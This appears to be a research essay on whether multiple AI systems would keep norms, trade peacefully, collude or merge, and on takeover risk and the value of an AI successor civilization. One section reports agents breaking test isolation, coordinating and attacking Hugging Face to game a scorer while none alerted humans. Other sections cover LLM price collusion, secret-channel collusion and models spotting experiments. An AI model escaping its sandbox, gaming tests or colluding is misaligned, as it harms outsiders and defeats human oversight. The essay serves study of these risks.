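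One defection could break even a strong norm. Filan suggests in the AXRP interview that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate humans, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but says AIs might police one another to protect the system. He puts the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that advances so quickly that it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

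### Changing the payoffs by law

Assadi's argument depends on many AIs watching one another, whereas *AI Rights for Human Safety* models all AIs as one player and all humans as the other. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for the first AGI, because copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker.

Under present law an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to strike before it does. Each side can attack, which means permanently disabling the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In this table the AIs' payoff comes first:

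| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs from the earlier example multiplied by 1,000, but there is no second round. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment hardly helps, because it already expects deletion.

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make them work nearly all the time, but would have to treat them somewhat better. If an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and the humans exploiting it get 3,500, the AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The result is an unpleasant peace. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails, because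 humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than 3,000. The right also lacks credibility, since every improvement for the AI leaves humans worse off and humans could repeal the right.

Contracts are different because both parties gain. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Without a court, the sale is another prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5 for cheating successfully, 3 each for an honest exchange and 1 each if nothing changes hands. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, cheating yields only 2, and both sides prefer to honor the contract. The AI also needs the right to own what it receives and to sue anyone who damages it, which is why the proposal includes property and tort rights.

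No court could enforce a contract not to exterminate the other party, because no court would be left after a breach. In this model, the value of future sales deters an attack. At 3 per sale, 1,667 sales are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

That figure is calculated without discounting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting would generally only mean more rounds were needed. But that is true only if the players discount very little from one round to the next. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, all future trade is worth 300, and no number of sales is enough. A δ of 0.9994 requires extraordinary patience if the parties trade once a year, but if they trade daily, it means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80% of this year's, which is not especially patient.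 So the result requires either frequent trade or gains per trade much larger than 3.

The model also keeps the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000 while both sides get richer. If an attacker could seize what its victim had earned, the prize would grow with every sale. A war might destroy much of that wealth, but the model would have to show that.

Even in the finished model, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is the best response. Salib and Goldstein therefore give law a second function, as a public signal that humans intend to trade. They also cite evidence that commerce reduces violence between groups of people, including a randomized trial in which Israelis offered the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence gives the general idea some support, but Israelis and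 Palestinians have roughly the same abilities, and neither can expect to become a thousand times more capable than the other within a decade, as AI agents might relative to humans.

Peace is a weaker outcome than liberal norms. In an example from the same paper, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from war, and would accept a settlement that gave it more than that. If instead AIs have a 95% chance of winning and war destroys only 5%, AIs can expect about 90% from war and humans slightly under 5%. Both sides would then do better with any settlement that gives humans between about 5% and 10%. They would avoid war, but humans might have handed over most of what they owned under threat.

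### What humans could still sell

Trade can protect humans over the long run only if they continue to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300.

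Whether this works for humans and AIs depends on which resource AIs lack. If chips are scarce, an AI may pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, humans compete for the same resource and use it less efficiently, so the AI would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case. They suggest that more powerful AIs might remove the energy constraint, for instance by developing fusion. That is possible, but an AI with endless uses for energy could run short of it again.

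Tasmania is the hardest historical case for Assadi's version, which would protect even humans who had nothing to sell. In the 2026 AXRP interview he calls the British conquest of the island in the early nineteenth century the closest match to the conquest that AI pessimists fear. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia for some 12,000 years, and he says they had lost many technologies and had no government that could negotiate. Settlers killed many of them, and the authorities deported most of the survivors. He thinks humans would fare better because they would share a property system with AIs long before the gap in ability became that large. Filan agrees only that the gap could eventually become enormous. Negotiation was more feasible than Assadi suggests. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the remaining Tasmanians to leave their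 land, and most of those sent to Flinders Island died there. The Tasmanians could make an agreement but couldn't enforce it, and no third party was willing to enforce it for them. If the same were true of humans, their safety would depend on whether sharing a legal system for a few decades made AIs treat an attack on humans as an attack on the system.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to put populations of AI agents into games like these. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. An agent might cooperate for at least three reasons. It may copy the human text it learned from, which often praises fairness and discusses the prisoner's dilemma. It may respond to the incentives in the game. Or it may have a disposition to cooperate that would persist even if it became capable enough to cheat safely. All three can produce the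 same moves in a game of a dozen rounds.

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents played a donor game. In each round one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount. The donor got nothing back directly, but later donors could see how agents had behaved. Each generation had 12 agents, and the more successful half survived and passed their strategies on to newcomers. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much richer than populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude populations benefited. The results varied between runs of the same model.

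All the models faced the same incentives, so the differences in their behavior must have come from the models themselves. This counts against the idea that any rational agent will discover the same norms, though the weaker models may simply have failed to find the best strategy. Each population also consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions, but norm convergence is about agents with different goals, which is a harder case.

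*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether agents could share a resource without exhausting it. In one version, five agents fished a lake that held 100 tons. The fish they left doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each took 15, only 25 tons would remain, which would grow back to 50, too little for a second catch of the same size. The study covered 15 models in fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios. Most exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everybody did the same.

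Piatti and colleagues attributed many of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects, which suggests that more capable models would cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a later paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), found evidence against this using a public goods game, in which everyone gains from a common fund but each player gains more by not contributing. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary chat models did so consistently. One explanation is that the ordinary models were imitating decent people, while the reasoning models had worked out that they would gain more by free riding. Both findings could be right, since better reasoning helps an agent see the value of a lasting resource as well as ways to exploit the others.

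Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied a different sort of norm in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of 24 to 200 agents met in random pairs, where each agent picked a name from a list and both gained if they picked the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name without central direction. Populations sometimes favored a name that individual agents had shown no preference for, and a committed minority could switch the whole group to another name.

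Nobody gains by cheating in a naming game, so it can't show that agents would resist the temptation to steal. It is more relevant to Assadi's claim that secure property is a focal point. If he is right, AIs might converge on a property rule quickly and without a ruler. But that rule could just as well leave humans out, and a determined minority might be able to replace a good rule.

### What the 2026 studies add

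Several newer studies focus on the rules around the agents rather than the agents themselves. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the number of agents, their costs and how they valued goods the same, and changed only the trading rules. The outcomes differed, which the paper takes as evidence that such results come from agents "embedded in institutions". This supports Sutton's view that we should work on the environment AIs live in. It also means that inferring from one market what the same agents would do in another is risky, especially if they had designed the second market themselves.

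Whether AIs would create good rules is a separate question. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) defines a society of agents partly by the rules that its host platform imposes, so it excludes open networks of autonomous agents, which lack such rules. This definition is reasonable for a field of study, but AIs that had escaped human control would be closer to an open network. We can learn little from agents on a platform that punishes manipulation about whether agents would punish it without the platform. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) argues that scarcity and dependence on shared resources could lead agents to develop their own institutions. It warns that if some agents have authority over how to allocate resources, lasting inequality can follow even when no agent intends it.

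Other papers examine why agents cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies, as its title indicates, agents that cooperate without adapting. It uses a collective-risk dilemma, in which members of a group contribute toward a target and risk losing what they kept if the group misses it. An agent that contributes the same amount whatever the others do is not following the logic of repeated games, because the threat of losing their cooperation doesn't influence it. Such an agent would be easy to exploit, and in a competitive market others might replace it with a less generous one. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) examines how prompts about a norm's usefulness change the way models use a community's beliefs, which is one way to tell whether they are imitating the community or calculating what is useful. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) proposes using the mechanism that produces a behavior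 to judge whether a norm has emerged, and runs its simulations on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI models.

Researchers could use the repeated-game condition to test whether an agent follows incentives or imitates cooperative people. Suppose agents know that each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another. With R = 3 and P = 1, an agent that follows incentives could cooperate when T is 5, since 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.5, but should betray when T is 20, since the threshold rises to 0.89. An agent that imitates cooperative people might cooperate in both games. It might also change its behavior when researchers keep the payoffs but describe the game as a war instead of a business partnership, which should make no difference to an agent that only follows incentives.

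It is harder to test whether cooperation would survive greater capability. The agents would need a real opportunity to betray someone without being caught, and they would have to believe it was real. More capable models are also likely to be better at recognizing experiments, so good behavior in the laboratory could become less informative as the question becomes more urgent.

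## Judging whether many AI systems would remain separate powers

Decentralized development depends on AIs cooperating well enough to keep their contracts, but not so closely that they act as a single agent. If they do, humans face a singleton, even if many different companies built the AIs.

### Merging by agreement

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai described one way AIs might stop being separate powers. He started with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts, and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates another, because the merged company's managers may not do what its owners want. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue both their goals, and it would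 have no managers with goals of their own.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each owns half of each of two iron mines. The first mine can supply 10 tons of paperclips or 4 tons of staples, and the second can supply 4 tons of paperclips or 10 of staples. Working alone, each AI gets 5 + 2 = 7 tons of its product. A merged AI that values both products equally would use the first mine for paperclips and the second for staples, making 10 tons of each. The two AIs could get the same result by trading, but each would have to rely on the other to deliver. Merging also takes some trust, though perhaps not much. They could agree on a design, build the new AI where both could inspect it, and hand over their resources a little at a time, so that neither gained much by cheating partway.

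In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai uses this idea to dispute Hanson's hope that AIs would protect humans with the same law they used among themselves. AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace with each other, so Dai thinks that working to preserve human legal institutions would probably be futile. He also points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, competition would favor AIs that humans can't control. But this limit on merging also gives humans some protection as long as they can still switch AIs off.

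Dai's argument works best for AIs with explicit utility functions, which are rules that give every outcome a score. Two such rules can be added together, but no one can read such a rule out of today's language models or add it to another model's.

Another objection is that most technologies have not broken centuries-long trends in how people resolve conflicts, so AI might make agreements easier to make without making law obsolete. This is a reasonable starting point, but earlier technologies were never parties to the conflicts. Dai's side can add that designers will be able to try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that minds that coordinate well would outcompete the rest. That isn't certain either, because an agent that benefits from cooperation without contributing to it may do even better.

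The historical objection is more convincing as a point about timing. If AIs gradually get better at coordinating, power will probably concentrate gradually too, and people may notice while they can still respond. Perfect coordination might then arrive only after AIs were already running most things, which would spare people alive today but not their descendants.

### Copies and front-runners

Copies of one model don't need to negotiate a merger to act as one, and their developer can update them all at once. Whether they do act as one depends on their goals. Copies that all aim to make money for their company share a goal, but copies that each aim to complete their own task have different goals and might compete for computing time.

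Models from different developers may also be alike because they share training data and methods. This makes them more likely to have the same flaw, though it doesn't give them a common purpose.

Separate AIs could also stop being separate powers if one of them defeats the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that having many AIs makes this less likely, because an attacker has to beat every rival and an AI that isn't sure it is ahead has a strong reason to spend its time on defense. Suppose an attack on any one rival succeeds 90% of the time. Against ten rivals, the chance of beating all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all ten have the same weakness, it could be as high as 90%.

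More developers should also shorten the gap between the first AI and the second. But a short gap doesn't help if attacks take less time to prepare than defenses, and the draft cites work on cybersecurity in which attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. The draft also concedes that with more projects, humanity is less likely to decide against building such AIs at all and would find it harder to detect and disable the dangerous ones. It concludes that adding projects may not make humans safer overall, even though it favors a world with many AIs over a world with one.

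### Whether one aligned AI in ten is enough

Their preference rests on a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, which the draft argues is better than a single gamble.

With *n* independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 65% for 10 AIs and 88% for 20. The expected share of aligned AIs is still 10%, however many there are. Adding AIs therefore doesn't make the population any friendlier on average. It only makes a share close to 10% more likely, which is good for humans if 10% is enough and bad if it isn't:

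| Aligned AIs that humans need | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 20 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 65% | 88% |
| At least 20% of them | 10% | 26% | 13% |
| At least 30% of them | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| All of them | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

One aligned AI could be enough to protect humans if AIs settle their differences by bargaining. It could offer the others resources and labor they wanted in exchange for leaving humans alone, and in a very large economy they might give up little by agreeing. It could also warn humans about what the other AIs were planning.

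An aligned AI could even make a merger safe for humans if it negotiated the right terms. Suppose the merged AI maximizes 0.9 times the other AIs' goal plus 0.1 times human welfare, and each ton of material produces one unit of either. The merged AI will then spend every ton on the other AIs' goal, because a ton adds 0.9 to the total that way instead of 0.1. Humans would get something if the first few tons did them an enormous amount of good, as food and shelter would. Otherwise the aligned AI should insist on a guaranteed share of the material for them.

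The last row of the table applies if any unaligned AI could and would kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered disease that the others couldn't stop in time. The chance that all ten AIs are aligned is one in ten billion, so a single AI would be far safer. This assumption is too pessimistic if most unaligned AIs don't want to kill anybody. But even if only 2% of AIs are willing and able to kill everyone, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one of them is 18%, and for a group of twenty it is 33%. Humans could also die in a war between AIs, even if no AI started it to harm humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this risk, and say that as lasting conflict becomes less likely, a world with many AIs becomes safer than a world with one.

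In their draft, humans are supposed to gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Yet its model of conflict assumes that AIs don't bargain, because they would hide their strength and couldn't trust each other to keep a deal. Concessions by a weaker AI would only make it easier for the stronger one to attack it later. If that is right, a coalition's promises to humans are also unreliable. If AIs can make binding deals, humans are more likely to be protected, but the AIs can also collude more easily.

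All these figures assume that the AIs turn out aligned or unaligned independently of one another. If there is instead a 50% chance that their common training makes all ten turn out alike, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 38%. That chance falls to about 16% if they are 90% likely to turn out alike, and to 10%, the same as for a single AI, if they are certain to.

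But similarity helps if humans need every AI to be aligned. The chance of that rises from almost nothing to 5%, 9% and 10% in the same three cases. A shared method might also raise the 10% itself, and the draft notes that a more varied population could be harder to align with any one strategy. Someone who thinks a single hostile AI would be fatal should therefore want every developer to use the best known method, while someone who thinks one friendly AI would be enough has more reason to want them to try different methods.

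### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Around 700 later took part in the attack.

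Many of the agents shared a problem. Faults in the test made their tasks impossible to complete honestly, and they wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI classified these interests, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

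Some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to get information for the others. The logic of repeated games doesn't explain this well, because an agent whose run is over can't benefit when others return the favor. The investigators also didn't notice agents trying to free ride. Many agents wrote in their reasoning about helping their "peers" or the "collective", as though they were on a team.

The agents also developed rules. They claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and recognized vetoes. When one file disappeared, an agent with a backup hesitated because the file belonged to another agent. It announced a countdown and uploaded the backup only when no one objected. The owner later thanked it. After some cases of impersonation, agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules often failed, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object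 to a risky plan.

This is some of the best evidence so far that AI agents can invent norms like property without anyone telling them to. It is also evidence that such norms need not protect outsiders. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it thought the email would be manipulative, and the agent that proposed the plan backed down. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

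The incident is weaker evidence about a world with many developers, because all the agents came from one company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full investigation, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also had little reason to compete, since a trick that fooled the scorer for one could help them all. They rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, and nothing suggests that they were trying to take power. The incident does show that many agents, each with its own task and supposedly its own sealed environment, can quickly become a group.

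### Collusion between models from different developers

To test whether models from rival companies collude, researchers have had them set prices. Sellers collude when they all keep prices high at their customers' expense, which they can do without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds, using inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers could see past prices but could not communicate. If three sellers charged the monopoly price, the fourth could at first raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging less.

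Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that sellers captured. All-Claude markets captured 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, though their prices drifted above the monopoly level instead of falling to the competitive one. Mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from single-model markets. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion, because it opened with high prices that the others could follow. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly and took its customers.

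Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. So the number of companies behind the AIs doesn't seem to matter much by itself. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that some other differences matter more. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one of the two cared only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

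Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four-seller markets were heavily collusive, but the difference may come from the models used. Keppo and colleagues ran their agents on a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's models colluded much less than Claude or Gemini in Lee's experiment.

It is unclear how collusion changes as models become more capable. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of groups of agents meant to cooperate on a task, gave two of the agents a secret channel. Some models then colluded without being told to, and larger models tended to collude less. The audit presents this as exploratory and ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion about any one model.

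Keeping prices high is also much easier than seizing power together. A seller that raises its price loses little if the others don't follow, because it can lower the price again in the next round. An AI that joins a revolt may not get a second chance, so it would need far more confidence in its partners. These experiments show that AIs from different companies can cooperate in ways that harm outsiders, but they provide little evidence of how far that cooperation would go when the risks are high.

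### Keeping AIs separate

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that a regulator who wants AIs to stay separate should consider the AIs' aims and what they can see, as well as who built them. Ten companies whose AIs have similar aims and share data could be easier to coordinate than five whose AIs differ. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favor of many AI powers, recommends giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task, so that an intruder who takes over one part can't easily reach the others. This would also make it harder for agents to find each other, which OpenAI's isolation failed to prevent. The essay also favors narrow, specialized AIs over general agents.

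The paper also suggests that AIs able to read each other's code could make agreements that would otherwise be too risky. Such AIs might help people escape arms races and similar traps. But this ability could also work against separation, because the AIs would find it easier to trust each other in a conspiracy unless humans, or AIs loyal to humans, could read the code as well.

Instructions alone seem to be a poor safeguard against collusion. Lee reports that in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, telling the models not to collude didn't reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Among real developers, enforcement would require someone with the power to inspect and penalize all of them, as a competition authority does with companies. A world of many separate AI powers might therefore need a fairly strong central regulator to keep them separate.

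## Judging how far a successor AI civilization lowers the value of preventing extinction

Even a strong regulator might fail to keep AIs separate, and humans could then die out while the AIs carried on. The size of the loss would depend partly on what the AIs did next. Let V_H be the value of a future that humans lead and V_A the value of the successor civilization, each added up over the whole future. If a policy lowers the probability of extinction by AI by Δp, its long-run value is

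Δp × (V_H − V_A).

The lives of people alive today are counted separately, because extinction would kill them whatever came afterwards. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore also saves about 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation.

### The size of the discount

Set V_H at 1. Nobody has measured V_A, so the values here are illustrative:

| What follows human extinction | V_A | Long-run value of a one-point cut |
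|---|---|---|
| An AI civilization worth nothing | 0 | 0.01 |
| An AI civilization almost as good as ours | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| An AI civilization better than ours | 1.2 | −0.002 |
| No civilization at all, as after a large asteroid | none | 0.01 |

Leaving aside people alive today, someone who puts V_A at 0.8 should care five times as much about a percentage point of extinction risk from asteroids as about a percentage point from AI.

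The last row assumes that if humans vanished and left no AIs, nobody else would use the space we might have settled. A commenter on a 2018 post by Paul Christiano questioned this assumption. If valuable alien life could have spread there, a worthless AI civilization that took the space first would be worse than no successor, and V_A would be negative.

Even a large discount can leave preventing extinction with a very large value. If V_H is a quadrillion good lives and V_A is 0.8 times V_H, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth two trillion lives in the long run, about 25,000 times the 80 million it saves now. If V_A is 1.2 times V_H, the same cut loses two trillion lives, and a strict total utilitarian should hope that it fails. Matthew Barnett, who isn't a strict total utilitarian, accepts in his 2024 analysis that utilitarianism might favor creating unaligned AIs even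 if this led to human extinction. Some readers may take this implication as a reason to doubt the theory.

### How much of the discount AI cooperation can supply

V_A depends on at least three things: the chance that the AIs have moral status, meaning that their lives matter for their own sake; the chance that they live under good norms; and the value of their civilization if both are true. With illustrative figures of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8,

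V_A = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2,

and a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth 0.008. If someone then becomes certain that AIs would live under good norms, V_A rises to 0.4 and the cut is still worth 0.006. Complete confidence in AI cooperation has taken off only a quarter. To reach a V_A of 0.8, she must also be certain that the AIs have moral status. The experiments on norm convergence can't help her there, because machines that feel nothing could keep every contract.

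She also needs the chance of good norms among AIs *that have outlived humanity*, which may be much lower than the chance among AIs in general. Suppose 80% of the AI societies that might arise would have good norms, and that humans die out in 2% of those and in 30% of the rest. The probability of extinction is then 1.6% with good norms and 6% without them. Only 1.6/7.6 of the extinction cases, or 21%, involve good norms, and V_A is about 0.08. In this example, her confidence in cooperation makes her estimate of extinction risk much lower, but she still expects that any AIs that outlived humanity would probably lack good norms. The chance of good norms would be higher if humans had died out peacefully, such as by having too few children.

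The multiplication also treats a society without good norms as worth nothing, which may be too generous. Another commenter on Christiano's post, who co-wrote a paper on risks of extreme suffering, pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behavior well. An AI indifferent to suffering might build worker minds that feel pain for the same reason. If a badly run society of AIs with moral status is worth −0.4, V_A in the original example falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Certainty about good norms would still raise it to 0.4, so norms account for more of the discount. But those norms would have to protect the workers, and AIs that respect each other's property might treat the workers as property.

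The 0.8 is the least certain of the three figures. Barnett thinks AIs could produce more well-being from the same matter and energy than humans can. If a good AI civilization were worth 3, V_A would be 0.75 with even odds of good norms and 1.5 if good norms were certain. Confidence in cooperation would then reverse the sign of the answer, but only if we assume AIs can be that much happier or more numerous than humans.

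### Whether the AIs would matter morally

Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious, whether or not they share human goals. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way.

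Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argued that an animal has to learn and think with the same brain at the same time, and that pleasure and pain may be evolution's solution to that problem. Developers train an AI by adjusting its weights from outside, and the model never receives the reward signal as an input, so it is unclear what would function as pain. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20% and called the number made up. Even if that estimate is accurate, conscious AIs remain quite possible. The octopus example is still weaker than it looks, because octopuses and humans both evolved under the constraint Shah describes.

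Some moral views don't require consciousness for moral status. A preference utilitarian counts the satisfaction of preferences, and advanced AIs will probably have preferences in at least a functional sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also unusually open to respecting AIs that may not be sentient. He imagines aliens who decide that humans lack the mental architecture they care about. We would want them to hesitate before mistreating us on that basis, so perhaps we should hesitate before mistreating AIs on similar grounds.

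### Barnett's three moral views

Barnett's 2024 analysis asks what alignment and delay are worth to people with three different moral outlooks. Longtermist total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being over the whole future. Species preservationists want humanity to continue as a species, beyond what they want for any individual. Near-termists care mainly about people who are alive now or will be within a century or so. His conclusions are:

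| Moral view | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist total utilitarianism | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, and plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Species preservationism | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Near-termism | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Probably negative if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

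Barnett's first row rests on the claim that human preferences are not very utilitarian. Few people want to add happy beings to the universe for its own sake. Most want to preserve wild land, though a utilitarian might prefer to cover it with datacenters full of happy AIs. If alignment succeeds, Barnett expects people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. A small, rich human population could then have less total well-being than a vast population of poorer AIs. He puts the chance that alignment work is harmful on utilitarian grounds above 30%, and perhaps above 40%.

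In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett uses "unaligned" in a mild sense. He compares unaligned AIs to employees, who don't share all of their employer's goals but are usually docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He assumes that developers would keep training AIs on human data and shaping them to be agreeable even if every alignment researcher quit. He was answering Shah, who suspected that Barnett was in effect saying alignment had gone fairly well. The sense of the word matters for the formula because V_A is the value of a civilization founded by AIs that outlived humanity. If those AIs killed everyone, they were very unlike docile employees, and Barnett's reasons for expecting familiar values apply to them less.

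Barnett thinks many people who call themselves utilitarians are really species preservationists, and he rejects that view as speciesist. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound impartial. He also compares two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another century in utopia, after which humans die painlessly and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspects most people would choose the first, and they probably would. But the two futures also differ enormously in how well people alive today fare, so the example shows only that people care about more than the survival of the species.

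Some reasons for preferring human successors have little to do with genes. A commenter on Barnett's later argument against delay said that people inherit obligations from the past and owe something similar to the next generation, so we have no right to trade away humanity's influence over the future. Someone may also want her language, her city or the work of her profession to continue. Barnett's three views don't cover this kind of partiality, which is toward things that people made and passed on.

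### The one-in-three threshold and the price of delay

Barnett takes the threshold in his table from the economist Chad Jones, who modeled how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose a life at today's income is worth 6 units and AI would make everyone 20 times richer. If every doubling of income is worth the same (logarithmic utility), the gain is about 3 units, and the gamble pays when

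(1 − p) × 9 > 6,

where p is the probability of extinction. The limit is one in three, which is also about what Jones's logarithmic model can tolerate. But suppose extra income loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If a small raise today is worth the same as before, even infinite wealth adds only 1 unit, and the limit falls to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

Longer lives change this, because if AI doubled the years people had left, at the same quality, a life would be worth 12 units and the limit would be 50%, however little people valued extra income. Jones similarly found that AI could be worth large risks if it greatly reduced mortality. The near-termist case against delay therefore depends heavily on AI's medical benefits, and a person who doubts that AI will cure aging soon should accept much less risk than one in three.

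The threshold also applies only to a choice between building AI at a given risk and never building it. A government considering delay needs to know how much each year of waiting would lower the risk. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, well below the threshold, should still welcome a one-year delay if it would halve that risk.

Barnett worked out a case of this kind when he defended his later argument against delay. He supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If AI-driven medicine could have saved all of them, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die who could have been saved, in exchange for removing a 1% risk to everyone. To break even, a pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.83 percentage points per year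 of delay, or about 0.4 points if AI could have prevented only half of the deaths. The commenter he was answering agreed that a pause that reduced the risk by less than about one point a year would be bad if future lives counted for nothing, but expected a larger reduction.

Counting future lives changes the result, even after a large discount. On the same figures, the pause causes roughly 600 million more deaths among people now alive than it prevents. With a quadrillion lives at stake, it also brings a long-run gain of 10 trillion × (1 − V_A), which equals that loss when V_A is about 0.99994. A longtermist who thinks an AI civilization would be worth 80% or even 99% as much as a human one should therefore still accept the pause, if she trusts the other figures. To reject it, she would have to expect V_A to be nearly as high as V_H, or higher, or give the far future much less weight. Barnett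 does some of each, since he thinks the utilitarian comparison could go either way and also gives independent weight to people now alive.

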